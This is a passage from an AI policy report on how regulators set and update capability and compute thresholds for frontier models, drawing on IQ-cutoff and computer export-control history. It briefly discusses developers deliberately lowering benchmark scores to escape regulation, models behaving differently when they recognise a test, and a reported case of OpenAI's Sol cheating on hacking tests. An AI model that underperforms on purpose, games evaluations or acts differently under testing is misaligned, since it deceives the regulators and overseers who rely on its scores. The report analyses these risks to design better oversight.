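In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or data-exchange speed. The government soon relented, and by August it expected 15 per cent of the revenue from H20 sales to China. Fortune (2025) reported that the government had published no regulation requiring this.

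Nvidia's designs were easy to spot because anyone could compare a chip's published specifications with the limits. But an AI developer that designs a training run to stay under 10^25 operations doesn't have to publish anything that would show it.

### Incentives to score high and low

Developers want high benchmark scores because they attract customers and investors. A law that applied to models above a certain benchmark score would give developers a reason to want low ones. So far there is much more evidence of inflated scores than of deflated ones, since no major AI law yet uses such a trigger.

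The simplest form of inflation is contamination, when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote new questions to match a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new questions, although the leading models showed little difference. Contamination has since affected harder tests. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark that Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend for the EU, after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the published solutions. Later that year it had similar doubts about Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. Contamination can happen without cheating, because developers train on huge amounts of internet text, which includes public benchmarks.

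Companies can also choose which results to show. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is a 95 per cent margin, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high on average by chance. Real versions differ, so choosing the highest-scoring one would raise a company's score by more, and part of that increase would reflect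 real differences in capability.

Singh and colleagues also trained models on different amounts of data from the site. Raising that data's share from zero to 70 per cent increased the success rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks. The researchers acknowledge that several of them worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Their simulations are also inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and 50 points from twenty in another. The experiment with identical models is better evidence because it used the real site.

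English parents had a similar reason to prepare their children for the eleven-plus. British studies in the early 1950s, including work by the psychologist Philip Vernon, put the average gain from practice papers and coaching at roughly ten IQ points. Suppose an area had grammar-school places for a fifth of its children. The pass mark would be about 113, and 23 per cent of children would score within ten points below it, so coaching could lift more children over the mark than there were places. Some education authorities responded by giving every child practice. An AI regulator can similarly make sure that testers put the same effort into bringing out each model's best performance. But preparation can distort a model's score more than a child's, because a developer can train the model on the exact questions and the model can retain thousands of answers.

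A cutoff that triggers regulation would give developers a reason to score low instead of high. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that a developer might make its model worse at all the benchmarks, or only at the one that lowers the composite score most, or might test it badly. Their plan to save money by stopping early would make this easier, because the regulator would end the assessment after MMLU-Pro if a model scored below 65 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 scored 76.3 per cent, so a loss of just over 11 percentage points would be enough to avoid the remaining tests. Without early stopping, it would have to lose 32 points on MMLU-Pro, with its other results unchanged, to bring its composite score from 1.83 to below the example cutoff of 0.99.

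A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, whether or not its developer intended this.

### How well the proposed defences work

Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage developers from seeking low scores, since customers may think a model with poor results is a poor product. This is plausible for general benchmarks, given how hard companies work to climb leaderboards. The argument fails for tests of dangerous skills, because few customers will mind if a chatbot seems bad at designing biological weapons. It also fails if a company can send the regulator one result and advertise another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's published scores of 68.0 and 84.8 per cent on the same science test were both honest, but a company could submit only the lower one and advertise the higher. A regulator should ask for both scores and the settings that produced them.

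Vanschoren notes that AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, already mixes public and hidden prompts to prevent gaming. If a model does much better or much worse on the public prompts than on similar hidden ones, the developer may have trained it on the public ones. This comparison would not catch a developer that weakened its model across a whole subject, because both scores would fall together.

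Questions are also hard to keep hidden, because when testers send them to a model running on the developer's computers, the developer can record them. Singh and colleagues found that companies hosting their own models on Chatbot Arena could collect every prompt those models received. A regulator therefore needs to run the model on its own machines or write new questions for each test. Outsiders also cannot check hidden questions for mistakes. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on organisations that conceal part or all of how they evaluate models.

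Retesting is the strongest defence against a false score. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The deception began to come out in 2014, when researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on the road. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models before release, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that it does so by agreement with developers and cannot legally require it.

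Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that a regulator's result should override the company's if the regulator gets substantially better performance "with the same methods". This would expose a company that had lied about its result, but not one that had deliberately chosen a weak method. The regulator should therefore also be free to try better prompts and tools.

Nobody can retest training compute in this way, because repeating a large training run would cost tens of millions of dollars. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests companies that run or monitor data centres might be able to verify the figures. But these companies might not know which model a job was for, and a developer could split a run between several suppliers.

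A developer's own staff are the people most likely to know whether it has manipulated a capability score. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest relying partly on whistleblowers to reveal whether a company trained on test questions to raise or lower its score. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report serious dangers or violations of the Act, although no publicly known case seems to involve a falsified capability score. Whistleblowers can reveal a secret instruction to make a model fail, but they are less useful against a firm that openly plans a training run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations, because it has done nothing unlawful for them to report.

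## Keeping the number current and avoiding lock-in

A cutoff can go wrong even if nobody tries to evade it, because the people or machines it sorts change while the number stays the same. Publishers of intelligence tests have dealt with this problem for decades. Their solution repeatedly moved children across legal cutoffs, even though the children's abilities had not changed and no official had decided to move them.

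### Rising scores and harder tests

An IQ of 100 is the average score of the people the publisher tested to set the scale. In 1984 the political scientist James Flynn collected 73 studies, covering nearly 7,500 Americans, in which each person took two tests with scales set in different years. They tended to score higher on the older test because the people used to set its scale had performed worse. Flynn calculated that average performance had risen by about 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or three points a decade. Psychologists now call this rise the *Flynn effect*.

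The average American of 1932 would have had an IQ of 86 by the standards of 1978. Flynn did not believe that people had been that much less intelligent, and he concluded in 1987 that IQ tests measured a problem-solving skill only weakly connected with intelligence. Anyone who thought IQ measured how much of some fixed thing people had in their heads had to explain why it had increased so quickly.

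Publishers deal with the rise by *renorming*. They test a new sample and reset its average to 100, which makes the test harder. On fresh norms, about 2.3 per cent of children score below 70. The publisher of the Wechsler test for children set its scale in the late 1940s and did not collect new norms until 1972. If all children gained three points a decade, the average child would have scored about 107.5 on the old scale by then, and only 0.6 per cent would have scored below 70. Switching to the new edition would have nearly quadrupled the share of children below the cutoff.

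Tomoe Kanaya, Matthew Scullin and Stephen Ceci looked for this effect in school records in 2003. They used nearly 9,000 special-education assessments from nine American school districts, from around the time the publisher replaced its 1972 norms with 1989 norms. Some children had taken the same edition twice, and others had taken the old edition and then the new one. Among children with borderline scores or mild retardation, those who switched to the new edition lost 5.6 points on average. They were also more likely to be diagnosed with mental retardation than similar children who repeated the same edition. The loss is close to the five or so points expected over those 17 years at Flynn's rate, which makes other explanations less likely, although the researchers could not assign children to editions at random.

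A child who had scored 73 on the old edition would typically have scored about 67 on the new one. Two classmates of equal ability could therefore end up on different sides of the cutoff if their school tested them in different years. The same problem affects death-penalty cases, where some American courts subtract about 0.3 points from a prisoner's score for each year since the publisher set the norms, and others refuse to.

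### The 1973 definition

In 1973 the American Association on Mental Deficiency, the main professional body in the field, lowered the IQ cutoff in its definition of mental retardation. Its 1959 manual had required intellectual functioning more than one standard deviation below average, an IQ below about 85, together with difficulty in everyday life. The new definition required more than two standard deviations, an IQ below about 70. Roughly 16 per cent of people score below 85 and 2.3 per cent below 70, so about one American in seven no longer met the test-score part of the definition. Far fewer lost a diagnosis, because most people with an IQ of 80 manage everyday life well and never had one.

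Critics had complained for years that schools were labelling poor and minority children who coped well at home, and a presidential committee had called them "six-hour retarded" children. The new definition addressed that complaint, but it could also deprive a struggling child of extra teaching. At least everyone could see that the definition had changed and argue about it. By contrast, when publishers renormed a test, the legal cutoff stayed at 70, and few people outside psychology noticed that 70 had become a different standard.

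### Limits on computer exports

The closest precedent for a compute threshold is the US limit on exports of fast computers, which can help design nuclear weapons and break codes. Officials rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In early 1994 the Clinton administration raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. From January 1996 it set separate limits for different groups of countries. The most disputed group contained about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters needed a licence to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer in these countries, and the limit for civilian buyers rose as follows.

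| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, but it did not change for more than half of that time. After news emerged in 1997 that an American company had sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, Congress passed a law that year requiring exporters to notify the government before selling these countries any machine above 2,000 MTOPS. To raise that figure, the president had to report to Congress and wait 180 days. President Clinton raised it to 6,500 in July 1999, but the change could not take effect until January 2000. In the meantime, Apple released a desktop computer fast enough to exceed the old figure and advertised it with a film of tanks surrounding the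 machine. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

The unit, MTOPS, lasted longer than any of the limits set in it. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in December 2000 that MTOPS was outdated and that buyers could link several permitted machines into a more powerful one. The United States replaced it only in April 2006, after about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls agreed on a new measure in December 2005. The new measure counted trillions of high-precision calculations a second and gave extra weight to the processors used in specialised scientific machines. Its first limit was 0.75, and by 2018 officials had raised it to 29.

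Each increase followed what ordinary manufacturers were about to sell. Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart had explained the danger of this in *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 study for the government. They argued that a limit can work only if it is above the speed foreign buyers can already get elsewhere and below the speed dangerous uses require. Once buyers can get more speed elsewhere than dangerous uses require, no such limit exists. An official who keeps raising the number to match the market may not notice that this has happened.

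### The EU's 10^25

Article 51 of the AI Act obliges the European Commission to amend the threshold of 10^25 operations "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, normally within three months. In its published Q&A on the Act, the Commission says that it could change the value or add further thresholds so that the rule continues to single out the most advanced models.

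In 2025 Erben and colleagues advised the Commission to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and review it twice a year. They thought the lower threshold would capture too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on local firms, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who has long warned about the technology's dangers, was among the experts who supported both a revision and a way for companies to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief governments that September.

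LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that, as of February 2026, listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. The same list gave low priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk, which is odd because those criteria are the Commission's means of catching dangerous models that the threshold misses. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change.

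EU legislators amended the Act in May 2026, chiefly to postpone its rules on high-risk systems, as the European Parliament's timeline records. In early December the threshold was still 10^25, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act to change it. The threshold now has greater consequences because, since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

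### How many models are above it

Epoch AI's list of 33 models at or above 10^25 runs only to mid-2025, so 33 is a minimum for today. Epoch AI estimated the compute for 25 of them, and only two, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were above 10^26. The change Erben and colleagues recommended would therefore have removed nearly all the models on the list from the presumption, including Mistral Large 2, from the leading French developer.

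Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 165 models would be above 10^25 by the end of 2028 (90 per cent range 103 to 306), and 81 would be above 10^26 (45 to 148). They projected the total computing power available for AI, assuming that it would grow about fourfold a year, and allocated 30 to 40 per cent of it to training models that companies would release. They then divided this share between large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023.

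In those years, developers used about ten times as much compute in total on each tenfold larger class of model. Each model in the larger class also used about ten times as much, so each class contained roughly the same number of models. With each further class that the largest models move above a fixed threshold, the number of models crossing it each year rises by one class's worth, so the total grows faster and faster. The count had already accelerated in this way at 10^23. Epoch AI found only two models above that level in 2020, but developers released more than 40 in 2023.

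These forecasts count models in general. The number that the EU regulates could be lower, because some companies will not sell their models in Europe, or higher, because others may take on duties by modifying someone else's model. The forecasts are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 if trends continued, but gave 10 and 80 as plausible alternatives. Erben and colleagues' projections for 10^25, covering August 2025 to August 2026, ranged from 25 models to 2,007.

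### Whether to raise or lower it

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If the EU wants to catch every model as capable as one trained with 10^25 operations in December 2023, when negotiators agreed on the Act, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. If it wants to pick out the models nearest the frontier, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the largest runs have grown about fivefold a year, and that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. In December 2023, the threshold was about a fifth of the largest known run, for Google's Gemini Ultra.

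| Purpose | Threshold in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The same level of ability, if the compute needed halves every nine months | 6 × 10^23 |
| No change | 1 × 10^25 |
| A fifth of the largest known run | 1 × 10^26 |
| The same position, if the largest runs have grown fivefold a year | 1.25 × 10^27 |

The highest of these figures is 2,000 times the lowest. The Act mentions better algorithms as a reason for amendment, which suggests a lower number, but it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests a higher one.

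Lowering the threshold to 6 × 10^23 would give the Commission far more work than it could do. In May 2025, Epoch AI already counted at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23. *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (LexisNexis, 2025) described the Commission as under-resourced, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, October 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because doing so would bring in many old models that nobody considers dangerous. They also point out that society can adapt to an ability once many people have it, for example by using AI to defend against attacks, so a model may need less scrutiny later than it did at first.

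New evidence from Anthropic makes a higher threshold harder to defend. The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) quotes a 4 December statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress and expected it to speed up as AI does more of the research. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), another user noted that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to exceed 10^26.

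In 2025, European experts advised the EU to raise its threshold from 10^25 to California's 10^26. If the EU had done so, it would have presumed no systemic risk from models that were at the frontier a year later. American states are already in that position. McCandlish said that Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's law, and that since June, a year after the European advice, it has recommended 10^25 to American legislators for large developers. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its rivals, and that a lower threshold would therefore bring more of its models under the law than most rivals would have brought in. That makes its advice more credible, although a lower threshold would also reach competitors whose totals Anthropic does not know.

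The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's proposed minimum for revenue or research spending would exempt small developers. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from only 12 developers, and a regulator can examine a company's safety procedures once for all its models. The Commission could therefore keep the threshold at 10^25, quickly exempt older models when companies contest the presumption, and spend most of its effort on the few developers with the strongest models. Raising the threshold would be a simpler way to reduce its workload, but the Commission would then have to rely on its power to designate models below it, which it does not appear to have used.

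### What keeps a number in place

A number can become locked in when many people have adapted to it, because changing it is then harder than choosing it was. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that laws are especially prone to this, partly because legislators often deliberately make them hard to change.

Copying between laws is the clearest cause of lock-in, because once several legislatures have adopted 10^26, each must vote separately to change it. The number also stays in law after its original justification has gone, since it was once above every model on the market and several have now passed it. South Korea's copy should be easier to update because it is in a government decree. For the export controls, waiting for some 40 countries to agree delayed a better measure, but once they had agreed, they could all change together.

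Money that companies have already spent on compliance seems to matter less, though in theory a company that has paid to meet a rule will defend it against change. American computer makers had years of experience with export licences, yet they kept asking for higher limits because each lost sale cost them more than the paperwork they had learned to do. The pressure in Europe has also been for change. This could be different once companies have built testing teams and signed long contracts around a particular threshold, but the EU's enforcement powers are only four months old.

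Keeping records comparable over time is harder with capability scores than with counts of training operations. Psychologists want an IQ of 100 to mean "average" in every edition, so they keep the number and change the test. When the makers of an AI capabilities index add benchmarks or refit the scale, they will likewise have to choose between preserving the old values and letting every model's score change. If the scores change, any law that mentions one will stop working as intended. Training compute avoids this problem because a run of 3 × 10^25 operations will still have the same count in ten years. A legislature can therefore move the cutoff without changing any developer's records.

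European developers with models between 10^25 and 10^26 would gain from the higher threshold, and France and Germany have argued for it on their behalf. They have not succeeded, and no company has visibly campaigned to keep 10^25 in Europe. The delay in changing the threshold may have more to do with disagreement about whether to raise or lower it. When some advisers want the number raised and new evidence suggests lowering it, officials can avoid offending either side by leaving it alone.

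The long freeze in the export limits had a different cause. Congress did not trust the administration to set the figure, so it put a number into law and made it slow to change. This fits Porter's account of why governments adopt strict numerical rules. Such a rule is hardest to correct where legislators most feared official discretion. The American Association on Mental Deficiency, by contrast, controlled its own definition and could cut the share of people below its cutoff by six-sevenths in a single revision.

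### Fixed, relative and scheduled thresholds

A fixed threshold is easy to understand but serves its purpose less well over time. Regulators could instead set it relative to the largest training run to date, for example at a tenth of that run's compute. Kumar and Manning projected that a rule of this kind would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 per cent range of 6 to 35. If Grok 4 is the reference, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and about six of the 25 models with Epoch AI compute estimates would meet it.

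This rule's weakness is that every developer's duties depend on one company's decision. If xAI trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and rivals' models could suddenly fall below it without becoming any safer. The largest run may also be secret, and Erben and colleagues warn that leading developers could time their disclosures to move the threshold. Relative thresholds suit benchmark scores better, since the scores are mainly useful for ranking models. A regulator could examine the 15 highest-scoring models each year, regardless of their compute.

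However, a relative threshold always captures some cases. On fresh norms, 2.3 per cent of children score below 70 even if every child has improved, and a rule for the top 15 models would cover 15 models even if all of them were harmless or the sixteenth were dangerous. A relative threshold works for deciding where a regulator should look first, but the regulator needs a fixed standard, based on what a model can do, to decide when that model needs stronger safeguards.

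The intelligence tests also show why the timing of updates matters. A cutoff of 70 on a regularly renormed test is a relative threshold, and most of the harm came from updating the norms rarely and in large steps. If the norms were updated every 25 years, the share of children scoring below 70 would fall from 2.3 to 0.6 per cent and then jump back, whereas with updates every five years it would fall only to about 1.8 per cent.

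A scheduled threshold changes on dates that the law sets in advance. The law might also specify the future values, for example by halving the threshold every nine months. Companies could then plan years ahead, and the number would change even if officials did nothing. But the schedule would lock in a forecast. IQ scores in Norway and Denmark began to fall in the 1990s after decades of gains, so a court that kept subtracting 0.3 points a year would have been correcting for a rise that had stopped. AI could be harder to forecast, particularly if McCandlish is right that it will speed up its own research.

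Setting the review dates in advance but leaving the threshold values open avoids most of this. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they roughly double between six-monthly reviews. Erben and colleagues warn that developers may time their projects around the reviews, and they lean towards a permanent body that can act whenever the evidence changes. Yet the Commission has had the power to act at any time and has not changed the threshold. A deadline for publishing either a new number or its reasons for keeping the old one would at least make inaction visible.

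A limit can also change after a specified event rather than on a set date. OpenAI's proposed common limits, which Kaplan discusses, would each hold until a company reached its monitoring milestone. This ties the number to its purpose. But someone has to judge whether the company has reached the milestone, and a company that wants to train a larger model should not be the only judge.

Frequent changes to the threshold burden developers. A developer plans its data centres three to twelve months before a training run, and the run usually takes two to six months. If the threshold were lowered halfway through, the company could face duties it had not budgeted for, and a small company might have to abandon the model. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish the range they expect future thresholds to be in, and avoid changing the rules during development except in an emergency.

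Companies can have this protection even if the number changes. A regulator could give six months' notice and apply the new threshold only to training runs that begin afterwards. If efficiency doubles every nine months, the ability achievable with a given amount of compute would increase by a factor of about 1.6 during the notice period, compared with a factor of 16 since December 2023.

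## Writing and checking a trigger that resists reification

A regulator can review a number properly only if the law states what the number is for. Drafters should therefore decide the number's purpose and legal effect before choosing a scale. Otherwise they may define the problem by whatever is easiest to count, such as training operations.

### Purpose and legal effect

A drafter starts by defining the harm the trigger is meant to prevent. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) is a useful precedent. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The drafter then names the construct, the ability that would let a model contribute to that harm, such as breaking into a power grid's control systems.

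Once both are in writing, officials can check whether a score still tracks them. The political drawback is that legislators must agree on which harms they fear, and the law won't cover any they leave out. This step has failed if officials can defend a model's classification only by repeating its score.

Next, the drafter decides whether the score will be a screen, a presumption or a verdict. A heavy duty should depend on more than the score, but weighing other evidence takes staff time. A regulator can check whether a screen has turned into a verdict by counting how often further review changes the outcome. Such a count in California's schools might have shown, years before the *Larry P.* trial, that the IQ score was determining most placements.

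### Four kinds of threshold

The third step is to choose the measures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* distinguishes four kinds of threshold and gives an example of each from outside AI.

| Kind | Example from another field | Possible measure for AI | When the developer knows the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | US firms with at most 10 employees are exempt from some injury records | Revenue or research spending | Before training |
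| Cost | US factories need a permit if they emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate |
| Model | Children's products in the US may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | Score on a test of hacking | After training |
| Impact | Online platforms in the EU have extra duties from 45 million monthly users | Number of users | After release |

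The California group recommends matching the measure to the law's aim. Revenue suits a law meant to spare start-ups, test results suit one meant to prevent misuse, and user numbers suit one concerned with disruption across society. Timing limits the choice, since a developer cannot follow rules about training data if it learns only after release that they applied.

Outsiders should also be able to check the measure. The group warns that when companies alone decide whether a law covers them, as they did under an earlier New York law on AI, hardly any might comply.

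*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that a law based on dangerous abilities can also give a company a reason not to look for them, if finding one would bring the company under the law. The duty to undergo testing should therefore depend on something other than test results, such as compute, number of users or spending. Test results can then determine which safeguards a model needs.

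This step has failed if the scores no longer predict how models perform on new tasks, or if a low-scoring model contributes to the harm the law names.

### Capability profiles

A capability profile scores a model separately on each ability, without adding up the scores. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends using profiles to decide which models are general-purpose under the EU's AI Act. From a list of 14 abilities, it selects four: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Two of these are each split into two parts, so each model gets six scores.

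Their method, ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), starts by having a language model follow written rubrics to rate how much of each ability a question demands. For example, a question might need hard logic but very little searching. The collection contains more than 16,000 rated questions.

To score a model on logic at a given level, testers use the questions that require that level of logic and leave out any that require a higher level of another ability. Otherwise a model might fail a logic question because it could not understand the wording. The model's score is the level at which it succeeds half the time, the same convention METR uses for time horizons.

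Burden and colleagues would like to tie the levels to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question. They suggest extrapolating from easier questions for level 5, because testers would need to recruit around 100,000 people to expect one success. The top of the scale, where a regulator would look for dangerous skills, would then be the least certain part.

The full version of ADeLe covers 18 abilities, and the ADeLe Team used it to check 14 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they listed every ability that its designers claimed to measure or that its questions demanded, then calculated the share that was both claimed and demanded. The highest share was 40 per cent, and nine benchmarks scored zero. MMLU-Pro, one of the four tests in the Joint Research Centre's composite score, scored 17 per cent.

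The researchers also tested whether the ratings could predict a model's success on kinds of task the predictor had not seen. Given one question the model answered correctly and one it got wrong, the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success 73 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Burden and colleagues write that ADeLe routinely reaches 85 per cent or more, but only the predictor for GPT-4o did so on unseen kinds of task.

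The ADeLe Team argue that their scale is more stable than the Epoch index, which depends on the other models and benchmarks in the data. They are promoting their own method, but their point is sound because a rubric does not change when a company releases a new model. They acknowledge that the first version dates from March 2025, before much stronger models appeared. That version also has no rubrics for hacking or weapons, so a law about dangerous abilities would need new ones.

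### How to combine several scores

Burden and colleagues compared three ways of averaging a model's six scores. The arithmetic mean adds them and divides by six. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the sixth root, and the harmonic mean divides six by the sum of their reciprocals. Both penalise a weak score more heavily than the arithmetic mean does.

For the 15 models in the study, the choice of average hardly mattered. OpenAI's o1 scored 5.33, 5.26 and 5.19 on the three averages, and most models varied less. Each model would stay on the same side of a cutoff of 3.5, 4.0 or 4.5 whichever average the regulator used.

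The position of the cutoff mattered far more. Eight models pass at 3.5, four at 4.0 and only o1 at 4.5. Burden and colleagues write that 4.0 fits people's intuitions about which models are truly general-purpose, and give GPT-4o as an example. But GPT-4o scores 3.90 in their table, below that cutoff. A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 passes with 4.13.

They also tried rules that count how many abilities reach the cutoff. Requiring every ability to reach it excluded models that fell short on only one, and changing the required number by one changed the result for several models. They suggest requiring three out of four as a possible compromise.

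These results are suited to judging whether a model is general-purpose, because a weakness counts against generality. But a single ability can make a model dangerous, however poor its other abilities are. Suppose model A scores 0.9 on hacking but only 0.2 each on biological weapons, chemical weapons and evading its operators' control, while model B scores 0.4 on all four.

| Way of combining the scores | Model A | Model B |
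|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.375 | 0.40 |
| Geometric mean | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Highest score | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Abilities at or above 0.70 | 1 | 0 |

All three averages rank B as more dangerous than A, and the averages that penalise weakness do so by a wider margin. A rule with a 0.70 cutoff for each ability flags A. This problem could not show up in the 15 real models because their abilities were fairly balanced.

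The right rule depends on how the harm would happen. If hacking alone could cause a disaster, the highest score matters. If an attack requires a model to hack a system, plan for weeks and avoid detection, the weakest of those abilities limits what it can do, and a balanced model like B may be more worrying than A. An average fits neither case well. It also treats a tenth of a point on hacking as equal to a tenth of a point on biology, although the two tests may differ greatly in difficulty.

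Separate cutoffs produce more false alarms. If a harmless model has a 5 per cent chance of crossing each cutoff by luck, and the errors are independent, its chance of crossing at least one is 19 per cent with four abilities and 60 per cent with 18. A law should therefore list few abilities and allow a model to be retested on any ability whose cutoff it crosses.

A profile of abilities also leaves out how a model tends to behave. OpenAI's Sol cheated on hacking tests far more often than the more capable Astra. For this reason, Vanschoren proposes pairing capability tests with safety benchmarks.

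### Users, revenue and companies

Some harms depend more on how many people use a model than on how capable it is. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, give the example of a chatbot with a slight political bias, which may barely affect any one person but could shift public debate if millions of people use it. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, which excludes people who only read something it wrote.

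Under their proposal, each company that offers access to models would report monthly how many people sent each model more than a set number of requests. Companies with fewer than several thousand users would be exempt, and reach would count towards systemic risk only when a model had millions of users. Reporting would start several months before officials chose the exact figures, because nobody yet knows how users are distributed. Annex XIII already presumes a high market impact at 10,000 registered business users.

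Counting users is harder when a customer builds an app on a model, since that one customer may represent a million people. Röttger and colleagues would require the app's operator to report too. They reject downloads and social media mentions as substitutes. They also reject surveys, because people often don't know which version of a model they are using.

Reach is a poor trigger for hacking or weapons safeguards, since a model with 200 users could help one of them cause a disaster. Officials can also reify reach if they treat five million users as an amount of influence without asking what those people use the model for.

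A revenue threshold mainly spares small firms. In California, a developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold must produce a high-level transparency report instead of a full safety framework, according to the State Assembly's analysis. A well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything has no revenue, so research spending is a better guide to what a company might build.

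Ball and Ramakrishnan would make company spending the main trigger. Their sample clause covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the models. The duties could also cover dangers that don't come from a single model, such as a stolen training method, a disloyal employee or many small models working together. Regulators would not have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one, because the company would regularly report any major new ability.

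A company could split its spending between subsidiaries, but banking law already handles this by looking at common control, and SB 53 defines "affiliate" in a similar way. Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to firms well behind the leaders, and they admit they have no very good answer. The California group adds that DeepSeek has shown how influential a small developer can be, and that company-wide figures may bring in large firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

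Spending is at least hard to reify, because few people would mistake $1 billion for an amount of danger. It is a good way to decide whom to watch, but officials still need tests to decide what safeguards a particular model requires.

### Error, appeal and expiry

The fourth step is to publish each score with its margin of error and set a band of scores within which officials review doubtful cases more closely. Without a band, a few lucky answers can decide a case. Companies inside the band will face delays. The band has no effect if officials publish the range but always base their decisions on the middle figure.

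The fifth step is to let companies rebut the presumption that a model is covered, and to let the regulator designate models that were wrongly left out. Wrongly including models and wrongly leaving them out are both common enough that correcting only one mistake would bias the rule. The drawback is legal argument, which favours companies with good lawyers. A regulator should worry if nobody ever wins a rebuttal, if only the largest companies do, or if it never designates a model.

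The sixth step is to separate the people who measure from the people who decide. Goddard's staff selected the immigrants, tested them and judged whether the results were plausible, so nobody was in a position to object. A tester who also decides may be tempted to adjust a borderline score to get a preferred outcome. However, separating the roles means that two public bodies must compete for the same few experts. The separation is probably not working if decision letters give no reason except the score, or if scores change after the deciding body has seen a draft.

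Finally, the law should set a date on which the number lapses unless the regulator gives new reasons for renewing or replacing it. The yearly review of SB 53's definitions can only lead to recommendations, according to the National Law Review. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let an agency replace its compute threshold from 2027, but the old number would have stayed in force if the agency did nothing.

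Expiry creates uncertainty, and companies may lobby to let the number lapse, so the law must specify what happens after it expires. The American statute behind the computer export limits expired in 1994, and presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in place for most of the next 24 years. A regulator defeats the purpose of the expiry date if it renews the same figure with the same explanation each time.

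American agencies also need to start early. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, public consultation on a rule can take from several months to several years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several more months. Congress can shorten the process by setting a deadline in the statute.

### A model clause

The clause below combines these steps. Its figures are only examples, and it assumes two separate public bodies, an Institute that tests models and an Agency that makes decisions.

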